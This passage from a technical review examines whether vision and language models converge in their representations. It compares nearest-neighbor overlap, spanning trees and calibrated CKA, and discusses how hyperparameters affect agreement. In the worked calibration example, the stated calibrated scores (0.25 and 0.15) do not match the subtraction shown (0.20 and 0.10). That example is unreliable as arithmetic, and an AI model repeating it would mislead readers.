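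The global part of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. In the pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of those that two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures whether models agree on each input's nearest neighbor, which helps explain why it correlated at 0.968 with neighbor overlap. Trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this sharing increases with model size.

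### A pair that passes a weak test and fails a strong one

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. Suppose model A places 101 inputs at uneven intervals along a line. Model B spreads the same inputs over 100 dimensions so that all pairs are almost the same distance apart, but ranking the pairs by distance still gives the same order as in A.

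| Test, for exact agreement | A and B |
|---|---|
| Same nearest neighbors for every input | pass |
| Same minimum spanning tree | pass |
| Same order of all distances, from shortest to longest | pass |
| Same distances up to an overall scale (CKA of 1) | fail |
| Same distances | fail |

Neighbor overlap between A and B is 1, but their CKA is about 0.10. Shuffling B's inputs gives about the same CKA, because all inputs are nearly equidistant in B. Calibrating against this shuffled baseline would therefore reduce the CKA to roughly zero. A study using neighbor overlap could correctly report perfect agreement between A and B, while one using calibrated CKA could correctly report none.

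Passing any test from the third row down guarantees passing every test above it, but passing one of the tests in the first two rows doesn't guarantee passing the other. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the tests as a lattice rather than a ladder. In a lattice, any two tests have a weakest test that is at least as strong as both. For the neighbor and tree tests, this is the test that requires agreement on both neighbors and trees. The Platonic hypothesis predicts agreement on the strong tests, since its idealized networks agree on all distances, but most of its evidence comes from neighbor overlap, one of the weaker tests.

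However, real models don't seem to differ the way A and B do. Shi and colleagues tried to predict one model's squared distances from the other's in 136 pairs of vision and language models. In the typical pair, an order-preserving curve of any shape explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did. So most of the mismatch between vision and language models involves the order of the distances, not just their sizes.

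### Calibrating the best of many layer pairs

The calibrated CKA results have another problem. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest score over all pairs of layers. Shi and colleagues show that this can remove or even reverse a trend. They measured the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA with vision models, where 1 means larger models always score higher.

| Language-model family | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
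|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The reversal happens when the score expected by chance grows faster than the raw score. Suppose the best raw CKA rises from 0.40 for a small model to 0.45 for a large one, while the threshold from shuffled inputs rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The calibrated score then falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The layer with the highest chance level tends to determine the threshold, and the best real score may come from a different layer. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the threshold, and the trend remained after calibration.

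Mismatched layers can't fully explain this. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, to −0.88, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. But when they compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the network, calibration did not change the trend's direction in any of the four families. The loss of the CKA trend is therefore weak evidence against global convergence.

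The evidence for convergence is fragile too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so a perfect increasing trend would appear by chance one time in six. Preprocessing can also matter more than calibration. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activations, as the original study did. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Even the neighbor trend, which had survived calibration in the tests by Gröger and colleagues, reversed without clipping.

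### Why neighborhoods might agree when distances do not

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation based on features. In its model, every input has a few attributes, such as "dog" or "snow", that are the same for all networks. A network represents the input as a sum of attribute directions, each multiplied by a strength, plus noise. The directions, strengths and noise can all depend on the network and how it was trained.

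If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, two inputs that share many attributes are close together in every network. How close depends on the strengths of the features, so an input can have roughly the same neighbors in two networks but at different distances. This would fit the experiments in which changing the optimizer seemed to change the strength of features more than which features were present.

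Bangachev and colleagues found some support for this in released models. Sparse autoencoder features usually agreed across models better than the original activations did. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones, as expected if the noise comes from too few training examples. If that is right, changing a hyperparameter probably matters most for rare features, where two networks are already least likely to agree.

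### What released models can show about hyperparameters

The models in these studies came from different developers, who presumably used different learning rates, schedules and batch sizes, yet models of the same kind agree well. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, overlap between two language models or two vision models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 on large sets where vision–language overlap collapsed. Distances among captions of the same kind of object also ranked very similarly across six language models from several families, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Ordinary differences in hyperparameters therefore don't prevent coarse agreement, and may not prevent some finer agreement. An untrained network might also put captions with similar wording close together, so testing untrained networks would help show how much of that correlation comes from training.

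Conclusions from released models apply mainly to ordinary hyperparameters, because developers release the models that trained well and borrow from each other's recipes. A learning rate ten times too high, or no weight decay at all, is unlikely to appear in these models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* itself lists researchers' shared preferences and the hardware they all use as possible reasons for convergence.

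Agreement about neighbors also doesn't show that two networks have the same features. Landau and Keren (2026) make a related point from the philosophy of mind in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. A state that responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in bad light, and correlations alone can't settle whether it represents dogs or something broader. They argue that one also has to look at how the rest of the system uses the state, much as ablation experiments do.

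Disagreement between released models is even harder to interpret because it has many other possible causes. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found that architecture was the main predictor of similarity among vision models, with transformers forming one tight cluster and convolutional networks a looser one. Nielsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were more similar when their training data and tasks overlapped more. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) held some of these factors fixed, for example by comparing seven CLIP models with the same architecture and objective but different training data. It concluded that no single design choice accounts for how universal a model's representations are. None of the comparisons it describes varied only the hyperparameters.

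Shi and colleagues computed the overlap of ten nearest neighbors on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned pictures. As a baseline, they included pairs of Pythia-410M models that differed only in their seeds, and this baseline may be the most useful result for hyperparameters. The last column is calculated from their median slopes.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Slope of log overlap against log set size | Overlap remaining after a 64-fold increase |
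|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, different seeds | 4 | −0.01 | 96% |
| Two vision models | 10 | −0.21 | 42% |
| Vision and language model | 15 | −0.57 | 9% |
| Unrelated models | – | −1.00 | 2% |

Models that share a setting keep agreeing as the test becomes finer, while the vision models, which differ in more ways, gradually stop agreeing. If two language models trained on the same text at different learning rates had a slope near zero and overlapped as much as the seed pairs, the learning rate would have had little effect on which inputs the models place close together. A clearly steeper slope would mean that the learning rate had changed the fine structure but not the broad categories.
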